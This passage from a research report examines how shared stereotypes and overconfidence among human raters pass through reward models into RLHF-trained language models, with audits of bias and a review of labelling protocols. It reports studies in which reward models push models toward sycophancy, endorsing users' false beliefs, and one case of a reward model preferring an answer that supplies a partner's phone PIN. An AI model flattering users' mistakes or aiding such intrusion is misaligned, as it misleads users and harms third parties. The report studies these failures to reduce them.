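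Guidelines are another difference. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers often test raters before hiring them and give them criteria for each task, which might include concision or detail. Criteria give raters a basis for judgment other than the stereotype. Sap and colleagues accept that detailed definitions may make toxicity ratings vary less, but note that other researchers have still found bias against African American English in datasets whose raters had such definitions.

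Instructions can also encourage stereotyping. The six raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) read a description of a user and chose the response that served this person better, under instructions not to judge correctness. This is a sensible way to evaluate personalised answers, but it encourages raters to think about what the user is like. In Louvain, participants without information judged more readily when the instructions mentioned judging people.

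Raters also know that someone may check their work. In the essay experiment by Corneille and colleagues, people who expected to justify themselves were more cautious. That finding applies only partly to raters, because checks on their work often compare them with one another. Lodoen and Orchard note that OpenAI selected raters with high rates of agreement. A rater who relies on a stereotype that most of her colleagues share would easily pass such a check.

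These points suggest the effect is unlikely for code or mathematics and most likely for tasks where the rater has to imagine what would suit a particular person, such as personal advice or recommendations.

### What might make raters feel informed

Three features of labelling work could give raters a false impression of knowledge. All three are hypotheses.

A short user profile most resembles the hidden message in the Louvain study, because it seems to be about one individual. Suppose a user asks for ideas for a free Saturday, and the rater reads that he is a 58-year-old archivist from Leeds. His age and home town are almost no guide to how he likes to spend a Saturday, but they might make the rater feel that she knows him and can safely choose the quiet plan.

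Researchers already use profiles in this way, with mixed results. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) showed crowdworkers descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to predict which of two answers each respondent had given. The profiles helped a little. Three workers judged each case, and their majority was right in 190 of 300 cases (63%), where guessing would give 50%. The profiles seldom made people feel sure. The human judgement counted as highly certain in only 42 cases, of which 71% were right, compared with 62% of the rest.

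Raters can also tell that most of a user's profile is irrelevant to a given prompt. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged 3,973 combinations of a user attribute and a prompt, and marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant. Language models doing the same task marked 40% to 60%.

However, an irrelevant profile may still affect choices. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, compared responses written with and without knowledge of the user. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the response written without a profile 62.5% of the time, and evaluators who saw the user's true profile did so 54.8% of the time. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this shift, so about three percentage points did not depend on the profile being right. A false impression of knowledge would produce this kind of effect,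 but the benchmark did not measure stereotyping, and paid raters may respond differently from its evaluators.

An AI summary might have a similar effect. A rater who reads three sentences about a long conversation may feel that she has followed all of it, just as people who read half of the arguments about the school merger felt as well informed as those who had read them all. But a summary does contain real information about the user, so it could weaken a stereotype if it mentioned the right details, though a vague summary could strengthen one.

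A qualification badge, such as one certifying that a rater may judge medical prompts, seems less likely to increase stereotyping. It might make the rater overconfident about medicine, but it contains no information about any individual patient. If badges did increase stereotyping, social judgeability theory would not explain why.

### An experiment to test the link

An experimenter could test whether feeling informed makes stereotypes affect raters' labels more by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of outputs and varying only how informed each group feels. The two outputs in each pair need to be equal in quality, with one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

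Existing pairs don't quite suit the purpose. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses 2,123 pairs of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence, but the two sentences may differ in quality as well. It also uses sets of 240 pairs that differ only in a gendered expression, such as "he" or "she". These are well matched, but they include no user whom a rater could feel she knows.

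Writing new pairs would be better. In each prompt, an invented user could ask for a plan for a free Saturday, and the two outputs could be a quiet plan and a sociable plan of the same length. Half of the raters in each group would learn that the user is an archivist, and the other half that the user is a comedian. The quiet plan fits the stereotype of an archivist, and the sociable plan fits that of a comedian. Raters who ignore the occupation should choose the stereotypical plan 50% of the time overall, even if one plan is better, because they would favor the better plan equally in both versions and it fits the stereotype in only one.

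All raters would first do a warm-up task in which fragments of text flash past too quickly to read. The experimenter would then falsely tell half of them that the fragments came from these users' earlier conversations, and tell the other half that the fragments had nothing to do with the users. Everyone would judge 20 pairs and state their confidence in each choice. Finally, they would say how much they felt they knew about the users, which would show whether the false statement had increased that feeling.

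Suppose the control group chooses the stereotypical plan 50% of the time and the misinformed group 58% of the time. The number of independent judgements that each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.2436)}{0.08^2} \approx 605$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

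Labels from the same rater are correlated, because some people rely on stereotypes more than others. If each rater gives $m$ labels and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of labels grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,180 labels from 59 raters.

| Share choosing the stereotypical plan | Correlation within raters | Labels per group | Raters per group |
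|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 58% | 0 | 605 | 31 |
| 50% and 58% | 0.05 | 1,180 | 59 |
| 50% and 58% | 0.10 | 1,755 | 88 |
| 50% and 54% | 0.05 | 4,770 | 239 |

Halving the expected shift roughly quadruples the required sample size, so a pilot study should come first. The analysis also has to allow for correlation among each rater's choices. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) did this by clustering standard errors by reader, with 10,920 choices from 544 readers, about 20 each.

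The control group may already favour the stereotypical plan, since it has to choose something. That would barely change the sample size needed, because detecting a rise from 58% to 66% takes about 574 independent judgements. It would also show what uninformed raters do when they cannot withhold judgement, which is still an open question. If the two groups came out equal with 59 raters each, there could still be a shift of five or six percentage points in either direction.

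Researchers could tell a third group that the fragments were about archivists or comedians in general. As in the Louvain study, this would separate the effect of believing one knows the user from the effect of a hint that one ought to have an opinion.

The experiment could show that felt knowledge makes raters follow a stereotype, but not that it makes their labels less accurate, because an invented archivist has no real preference between the two plans. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need real users' own recorded choices, which Dong and colleagues had. Later experiments could replace occupation with gender or ethnicity, where people have stronger reasons to avoid stereotyping.

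Because the experiment deceives participants, an ethics committee would have to approve it and the researchers would have to debrief every participant. They should explain that the fragments contained nothing about the users, say why they claimed otherwise, and let participants withdraw their data. They should also keep the labels out of any real training set.

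## How does a shared bias in labels pass into the reward model?

If raters tend to prefer outputs that fit a stereotype, a reward model learns to count that fit as part of what makes an output good, because labels don't record reasons. We can calculate the effect under simple assumptions. Several research teams have audited finished reward models for biases, but an audit can rarely show whether raters caused the biases it finds.

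### Two stories about a surgeon

In the earlier example, a rater compared two stories about surgeons. This time, story A, about the woman, is slightly better written than story B, about the man. A's lead in quality, $q$, is 0.4 on the same scale as rewards. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who respond only to quality would choose A with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%.

Now suppose that every rater shares the stereotype of surgeons as men. If this adds $b$ to B's appeal, the probability becomes

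$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(q - b)$$

With $b = 0.6$, A wins $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45% of the labels. It is still the better story, but it loses most comparisons.

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several raters and take the majority verdict. This works well when the raters have no shared bias. A single rater then picks A, the better story, 60% of the time, a majority of 11 picks it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. With the bias, those figures fall to 45%, 37% and 16%, and a majority of 1,001 raters would pick A less than 0.1% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to pick the story that a single rater tends to pick, which with the bias is the worse one.

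Careless raters do much less damage than raters who share a bias. If each rater chose at random on a fifth of the pairs but otherwise responded only to quality, A would win 58% of the labels, and a majority vote of 101 raters would still be right about 95% of the time. Opposite biases largely cancel out. If half of the raters favoured the male surgeon by 0.6 and the other half favoured the female surgeon by 0.6, A would win 59%. If some raters favoured the male surgeon by 0.6 and the rest had no bias, the biased group would have to be about two-thirds of the raters for B to win most of the labels.

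### From the labels to the trained model

With enough labels, the reward gap between A and B matches the raters' split, so it is $q - b$, or −0.2. The model cannot infer from the data that this number combines a lead of 0.4 with a bias of 0.6.

The language model then trains against these rewards, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the model it started as. If training reaches its optimum, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two outputs:

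$$\frac{\pi(\text{A})}{\pi(\text{B})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{A})}{\pi_0(\text{B})} \times e^{(r_{\text{A}} - r_{\text{B}})/\beta}$$

At a penalty weight of 0.1, unbiased labels would multiply the odds of the model writing A, the better story, by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The biased labels multiply them by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If the model could write only these two stories and initially wrote each half of the time, it would end up writing A 98% of the time with unbiased labels and 12% of the time with biased ones.

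| Bias towards B | Share of labels A wins | Chance that a majority of 101 picks A | Odds of A after training, as a multiple of the starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 55 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 84% | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 16% | 0.14 |

If the shared bias is smaller than the difference in quality between two outputs, adding raters still improves the labels, but more slowly than it would without the bias. Stereotypes should therefore do the most harm where outputs are close in quality or where raters cannot see the difference.

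The lower the penalty weight, the more training exaggerates the raters' preference. At a weight of 1, a model that started with even odds would write A 45% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. In the experiment proposed in the previous section, raters who felt informed chose the stereotypical plan 58% of the time instead of 50%. If real raters did this with plans of equal quality, such a model trained at a weight of 0.1 would suggest the stereotypical plan 96% of the time.

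Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). If a model writes each story half of the time and makes four attempts, at least one will be B 94% of the time, and the biased reward model will select it. Even a tiny gap in B's favour would have the same effect, because only the order of the scores matters.

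These results assume that all raters share one bias, which is simply added to quality, and that they choose independently of each other. They also assume that the reward model has unlimited labels and fits them exactly, and that the policy reaches its optimum. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. In a real reward model, a bias from one kind of prompt can spread to others, or other pairs can outweigh it. The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 are invented, and a penalty weight is hard to interpret without the spread of the rewards. The example shows that a modest shared bias can reverse the effect of training, but not that this happens in practice.

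### Sycophancy as a test case

Researchers have studied this process most closely for sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed mathematically when training on preferences makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often than before.

Their main result covers any behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't. Training makes the behaviour more common if outputs that show it have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than outputs that don't, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, it is enough to compare average rewards. When it is weak, high rewards get so much weight that a few unusual outputs can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common. A reward model could therefore give corrections higher rewards than flattery on average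 and still make the trained model more sycophantic, if a few flattering answers get extremely high rewards.

The change also depends on how often the model showed the behaviour before training. If a model almost always corrects a certain mistake, it produces few sycophantic answers for training to reinforce. Likewise, biased labels would have little effect on a model that rarely wrote stereotypical stories.

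Shapira and colleagues then traced the rewards back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds. The researchers averaged the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get higher rewards on average whenever the mean log-odds are positive.

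The kind of answer that wins more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the labels against each of nine ordinary corrections but only 0.5% against an excellent tenth. It wins about 54% of all the labels, yet its average log-odds of winning is −0.16, so the corrections have the higher average reward. A developer who counts how often raters chose the stereotypical output could likewise misjudge which kind of output has the higher average reward.

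Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all of them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake got a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

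They then used best-of-N selection to test whether this gap predicted behaviour. As the number of sampled responses grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on prompts where it favoured correction.

These experiments are good evidence that a gap in rewards changes what users see, but weaker evidence about raters, because they began with finished reward models and did not measure anyone's bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it.

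They also derived the smallest penalty to subtract from the reward of agreeing answers that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the surgeon stories, the same approach would subtract 0.2 from B's reward, leaving the odds of A where they started. To get the 55-fold improvement that the difference in quality warrants, a developer would have to subtract 0.6, and that number can't be worked out from the labels alone. Either correction also needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

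### Shared conditions and correlated errors

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply similar mathematics to their untested idea about stressful working conditions. In one illustration, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, whose choices shift by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall share from 50% to 53% and creates a reward gap of about 0.12. At a penalty weight of 0.1, that gap would more than triple the odds of the favoured output.

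People often confuse correlated errors with systematic bias. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions may make correlated errors, so their labels contain less information than the same number of labels from independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels give an estimate only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. Correlated errors make the estimate of what raters prefer less precise without pushing it in a particular direction, whereas a systematic bias, such as a shared stereotype, pushes it in one direction even if every rater works alone. Recruiting from more companies would help with correlated errors, but it would help with a stereotype only if people elsewhere did not share it.

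### Stereotypes in finished reward models

Researchers can audit a reward model by giving it two texts that differ in whether they fit a stereotype and checking which one scores higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* is the broadest audit of this kind. It used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each have a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation.

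Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the pool, 12 significantly preferred the stereotypical continuation for gender and 12 for occupation, while none significantly preferred the anti-stereotypical one for either. For race, 7 preferred the stereotypical continuation and 7 the anti-stereotypical one.

A single overall score can hide differences between types of stereotype. Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded model, chose the stereotypical continuation in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. But it did so in 64% of the gender pairs, 58% of the occupation pairs, 43% of the race pairs and 40% of the religion pairs.

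A reward model that avoids stereotypes can still be bad. Of the five models the researchers studied in depth, InternLM2-7B had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypical text. But it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, whereas the other four chose the coherent sentence in 87% to 95%. Such a model might discard relevant answers in best-of-N selection. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B came to prefer coherent sentences and, overall, stereotypical ones, so part of its apparent fairness came from how the test was worded.

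The results also depend on the test. Of those five models, ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, but it looked almost perfectly neutral on Winogender, the study's set of pairs that differ only in a gendered word. The tests measure different things, since a model can be indifferent between "he" and "she" on average and still prefer sentences in which women behave stereotypically. StereoSet's pairs can also differ in quality, so some of the preference for stereotypical sentences may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

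An older audit, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found less agreement between models. It tested seven public reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. On StereoSet, two preferred the stereotypical continuation. Several others chose each of the three continuations about equally often, including the irrelevant one, so they may have been too weak to detect that a sentence made no sense.

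Elle also used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One model, Beaver, never chose that answer on any question, while another chose it very often.

Developers can't count on an instruction to remove a bias that a reward model learned in training. Elle told reward models whose views to represent by adding descriptions of a person's demographic group to the prompts. Of the five models tested this way, two became more likely to reward stereotypical text, one became less likely, and two hardly changed.

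### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer to each prompt is marked as better, and used software to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. Every model identified the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models.

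Some of the resulting mistakes concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when a prompt in standard English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the same prompt was in the dialect.

The models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals, even when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in standard English. Some users may want this, since earlier studies of chatbots have found that speakers don't always want a machine to imitate their dialect.

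Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them tweets in the dialect paired with a human translation into standard English. Nine of the 17 models scored the dialect significantly higher and six scored standard English higher, though many of the differences were tiny. The software's translations may therefore have scored lower partly because they were awkward. Speakers of the dialect had rated translations made by the same method at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But tweets without a prompt are unlike anything a reward model normally scores, so this test isn't clearly better than the one that used software translations.

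Reward models may be less accurate on a dialect because they were trained on too little of it, so lower accuracy alone does not show stereotyping. Mire and colleagues found that preference datasets contain little African American English. A preference for standard English when the content is the same comes closer to stereotyping, but it could also result from too few training examples.

### Confidence and surface cues

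Reward models also favour answers that claim to be certain. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also found that language models stated higher confidence and were more overconfident after RLHF than before it.

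Preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so raters probably did not directly teach these models to prefer a confidence score of 9 out of 10 to one of 2 out of 10. The models may have generalised from the raters' tendency to penalise hedging, which the counts in preference datasets showed, or they may have learned from ordinary text that high numbers go with good things.

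Training the reward model further can reduce the bias. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. A version of Llama 3 trained with it had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower on a set of school mathematics problems than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

The best comparison of reward models, people and training labels uses surface cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while keeping other features as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

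The reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39% of cases. Across the five cues, the average correlation between a cue and a response being chosen was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and moderately positive for reward models (+0.36). Because these judges on the whole mildly disliked the cues that the models rewarded, the models did more than copy a human weakness.

The models' training labels offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the labels favoured an answer 65.5% of the time when only it used a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it contained jargon. A reward model that cannot judge whether an answer is correct may rely heavily on cues like these, which weakly predict the labels and are easy to detect. By the formulas above, if jargon were the only difference between two answers, a 54.4% share would give a reward gap of about 0.18, and training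 at a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the jargon by almost six.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs in which the rejected answer contained the cue. After retraining, the models' preferences differed from people's much less often on vagueness and jargon, but slightly more often on lists and flattery. So changing the training pairs changes which answers a reward model scores higher. The five cues are not social stereotypes, but a reward model could also learn a stereotype more easily than quality if the stereotype is easy to detect in text.

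### Raters, pretraining or the choice of pairs

An audit gives one number, the difference between two scores, and at least three processes can contribute to it besides real differences in quality.

Raters may have preferred the stereotypical output, as in the surgeon example. But a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, in which surgeons are more often men. It may be biased toward the stereotypical story before it is trained on any labels, and the labels may be too few or too similar to change this.

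The choice of pairs can create a bias even if neither the raters nor the text does. Suppose a developer compares the outputs of a strong model and a weak one, and the strong model writes about male surgeons more often. The raters always choose the better story. If the better story has the male surgeon in 70% of the pairs where the surgeons' genders differ, a reward model that can't detect good writing will learn to give male surgeons an extra 0.85 points. The problem can affect benchmarks too. According to Mire and colleagues, some answers in RewardBench are labelled "better" only because a stronger model wrote them.

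*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that higher-ranked reward models were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but this relationship disappeared among models built on the same family of language models. A model's family predicted stereotype avoidance better than its ranking did. This suggests that pretraining matters, although developers who use the same family may also use similar preference data.

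The study also included 11 language models trained directly on preference pairs. These models have no separate reward score, so the researchers derive one from how much more likely the training made each output. This score largely excludes any stereotype the model had before that training. The models were close to neutral on gender, as one would expect if dedicated reward models had inherited much of their bias from pretraining. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

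On Winogender, some reward models leaned towards men and others towards women, even though their preference data partly overlapped. The researchers conclude that this bias is mostly specific to individual training runs. A strong bias shared by the raters should have pushed the models the same way, as long as the data contained enough relevant pairs. The more uniform preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet could come from the raters, or just as easily from the text that all language models are trained on.

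Separating these causes would require data that developers rarely publish. To measure the raters' contribution, a developer could show half of them the surgeon stories as written and the other half the same stories with the genders swapped. If the share of raters who choose a story changes with the surgeon's gender, the raters must be the cause, because the writing is otherwise the same. The swap also removes the effect of the choice of pairs, since each story appears equally often with a man and with a woman.

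The developer could then train reward models from two starting models, using two sets of labels for the same pairs. One set would come from raters who hold the stereotype strongly and the other from raters who do not. Comparing reward models trained on different labels would show how much of the raters' bias passes into the reward model, and comparing those trained from different starting models would show how much depends on pretraining. Each combination would need several training runs because individual runs seem to vary considerably.

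For existing datasets, it would help to know who rated each pair, which models wrote the outputs and how the developer selected them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available data usually consist of the prompts, the outputs and the choices, often with timestamps. Rater identities are sometimes missing, and records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing. Without rater identities, a researcher can't tell whether a bias in the labels comes from most of the raters or from a few who labelled many pairs.

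## Which labelling protocols reduce overconfidence and stereotyping?

Developers cannot correct labels for a stereotype without knowing how strong it is, so it makes sense to try to keep it out. They can change what they ask raters, whom they hire and how they combine the answers. The studies of these changes described here measured agreement, calibration, openness to expert opinion or the quality of the resulting reward model. None measured stereotyping, so any claim about how these changes affect it is inferred from the psychology experiments and the arithmetic of shared bias.

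In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a problem of mechanism design, where the goal is to find a procedure that trains a model to produce good outputs even if the judges have limited attention, biases and gaps in their knowledge. AISI lists as open questions whether it would help to weight labels by the raters' confidence, pool several raters' labels, let raters discuss their preferences first or give them more time. The agenda reports no results. AISI also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish, which is reasonable for the ibuprofen answers but less so for answers about how an invented archivist spends a free Saturday.

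The measures target different kinds of error, and several could reduce one kind while increasing another:

| Measure | What it should reduce | What it could make worse | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by confidence | Random error | Stereotyping by raters who feel informed | Other annotation, on pooled labels |
| "Cannot tell" options | Guesses, including stereotyped ones | Influence of overconfident raters | Psychology |
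| Graded preferences | Random error | Influence of overconfident raters | Preference labels |
| Separate criteria and written reasons | Reliance on a general impression | Time per label | Preference labels, on reward-model scores |
| Explaining the matter first | Overconfidence | Time per label, dropouts | Psychology |
| Feedback on known answers | Overconfidence | Confidence on harder tasks | Psychology |
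| Reminders about bias | Stereotyping that raters can notice | Trust in their own fairness | Psychology, indirectly |
| Clearer instructions | Random error | Any bias in the instructions | Other annotation |
| Discussion | Gaps in knowledge | Shared errors | Open question for AISI |
| More time | Missed errors | Number of labels | Open question for AISI |
| Specialist raters | Gaps in knowledge | Overclaiming | Preference labels, without a comparison group |
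| Mixed panels | Stereotypes that only some groups hold | Disagreement | Other annotation |
| AI judges | Random error | Biases learned from human labels | Other annotation and AI-written preference labels |

### Weighting labels by confidence

Suppose three raters compare two answers. Two of them choose A with 60% confidence, and the third chooses B with 90% confidence. A majority vote picks A. To take confidence into account, a developer can weight each vote by its log-odds:

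$$w = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. This is the right weight if the raters are well calibrated and make errors independently, and if neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand. Each vote for A then has a weight of 0.41 and the vote for B a weight of 2.20, so B wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds that B is better are 4 to 1.

But if the third rater is right only 55% of the time when she states 90% confidence, her vote should have a weight of 0.20. A then wins by 0.81 to 0.20.

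The developer cannot tell from the three labels which weights are correct. To find out, the developer needs to test the rater who says she is 90% sure on items with known answers and count how often she is right at that level of confidence. In this example, B should win only if she is right more than 69% of the time. The developer would need about 50 such judgements from her to distinguish 55% accuracy from 69% with reasonable certainty.

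A rater's agreement with other raters is a poor substitute for known answers when checking her calibration. If they all judge responses by length, they will agree with each other and she will look well calibrated.

AISI suggests that developers could give less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to all choices from raters whose confidence is inaccurate. Weighting individual choices helps only if raters are right more often when they feel surer. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, chat users were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one only about 60% of the time, so weights based on such confidence would contain little information.

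Confidence weighting could also strengthen a stereotype. In Louvain, people who falsely believed they had information about someone were more confident and stereotyped more. Suppose half the raters feel informed about the archivist, choose the quiet plan 58% of the time and state 80% confidence. The other half choose it 50% of the time and state 55% confidence. The quiet plan gets 54% of the vote if all votes count equally, but 57% with log-odds weights. Known-answer items would reveal the problem only if the stereotype led to the wrong answer on some of them.

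### How far to trust a pooled label

Developers who collect several labels per item also need to know how likely the combined label is to be right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of combining labels on 39 human-annotated datasets. The tasks included classifying images, sentiment and toxic comments, but the study did not look specifically at preference labels.

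Majority voting was underconfident when the researchers treated the share of votes as a probability. For example, if ten independent raters are each right 70% of the time and split seven to three, the odds that the seven are right are $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%, but the vote share is 70%.

The Dawid-Skene method (1979) was overconfident, probably because raters' errors are not independent. It estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among raters, then combines their labels as independent evidence. If the seven raters all chose the longer answer because it was longer, their votes provide little more evidence than one vote, and 97% is far too high. Singer and colleagues also assumed independent errors in their mathematical results and left dependent errors for later work.

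The average calibration error was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid-Skene. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene but only to 10.6 for majority voting. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so with $T = 2$ a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Choosing $T$ requires items with known answers. Averaging majority voting with Dawid-Skene before scaling reduced the error for majority voting to 8.5 points.

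Temperature scaling changes how sure the developer is of a pooled label but not which answer wins, so it would matter mainly to a developer who trains on probabilities instead of wins and losses. In the seven-to-three case, a probability of 97% would train a reward model to score the two answers 3.4 points apart, and one of 70% would train it to score them 0.85 points apart. The larger gap is right for estimating which answer is better, if the raters really are independent, and the smaller one is right for predicting how often people prefer the winning answer.

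### "Cannot tell", ties and grades

Forced choices do little harm if uninformed raters guess at random, but they do more if those raters pick the longer answer or the one that fits a stereotype. A "cannot tell" option would let raters skip pairs they cannot judge.

An option to abstain helps only when raters notice that they cannot tell which response is better. If raters behave like the participants in Louvain, the option would mostly remove labels from raters who know they are uninformed, leaving a larger share from raters who are uninformed without knowing it. Abstaining amounts to giving a label zero weight under confidence weighting, so it has the same weakness.

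*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for which three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better). The scale had no zero, so raters could not call a tie, though they could declare both responses invalid or skip a task they could not rate effectively. The researchers wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral and make them look closely at small differences.

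The data give this reasoning some support. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. But a shared taste for longer answers could also produce consistent preferences, and the project had no comparison group in which raters could mark a tie.

How developers process labels can matter as much as the scale. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and another 22% of the samples because their average label rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the labels became more accurate.

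Suppose five people rate the ibuprofen answers under these rules. A pharmacist thinks the answer with the kidney warning is much better (−3), while the others prefer the warmer answer (+1, +1, +1 and +2). Without the first step, the developer would average all five labels to +0.4, round that to zero and exclude the pair from training. Instead, the developer keeps only the three identical labels, and the reward model learns to prefer the answer without the warning. The filter protects against careless raters, but it can also discard the label of the one rater who knows better or does not share the others' stereotype.

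Raters can use grades to show how strongly they prefer an answer. In one reward model, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". The model's RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. It improved on safety and difficult chat prompts, but its reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0. Another method, which pushed for a larger reward gap when the preference was stronger, did not raise the overall score.

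The improvement is small, and RewardBench has since lost much of its value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper, points out that the best models score above 95% on the benchmark and that a reward model can recognise the preferred answer to some mathematics prompts by its formatting.

Grades also depend on who trains the raters. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters hired through Scale AI mostly chose "better" (±2). The company Translated managed the work in other languages, where average grades clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier. If a developer multiplies the loss by the grade, raters who habitually choose "much better" get three times the influence of those who choose "slightly better", whether or not they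 are more accurate.

### Separate criteria and written reasons

A rater who scores correctness separately from style has to ask whether the answer is true, which she might not do if she only picked a favourite. *HelpSteer*, the first dataset in the series, used this approach. About 200 American raters followed written guidelines for each criterion and each level of the scale, and at least two people reviewed every annotation (*HelpSteer*, 2023). The HelpSteer2 raters scored each of two responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them.

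Even when each criterion has its own question, a response's flaws on one can affect its score on another. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in responses that were merely irrelevant. In HelpSteer2, a reward model that learned all five scores did slightly worse on RewardBench than one that learned only helpfulness (92.4 compared with 93.0). This result is about using the scores in training, so it doesn't show whether giving them made the raters' choices more accurate. A developer could test that on pairs with known answers by having half of the raters score each criterion before choosing and the other half choose without scoring.

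Having raters write reasons for their choices should make them more careful if they expect someone to read those reasons, as accountability did in Corneille and colleagues' essay experiment. The HelpSteer3 raters had to justify each choice in one or two sentences.

Raters' written reasons did not help reward models learn. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to write a justification and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. They caution that the dataset was small and the raters wrote in free form, so more structured reasons might work better.

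Raters' written reasons could still help a developer find stereotypes. If a rater writes that a quiet day suits an archivist, a reviewer can see what she assumed and check whether anything in the prompt supports it. But a rater who has not noticed her assumption may write only that the plan was more relaxing.

### Explaining the matter first

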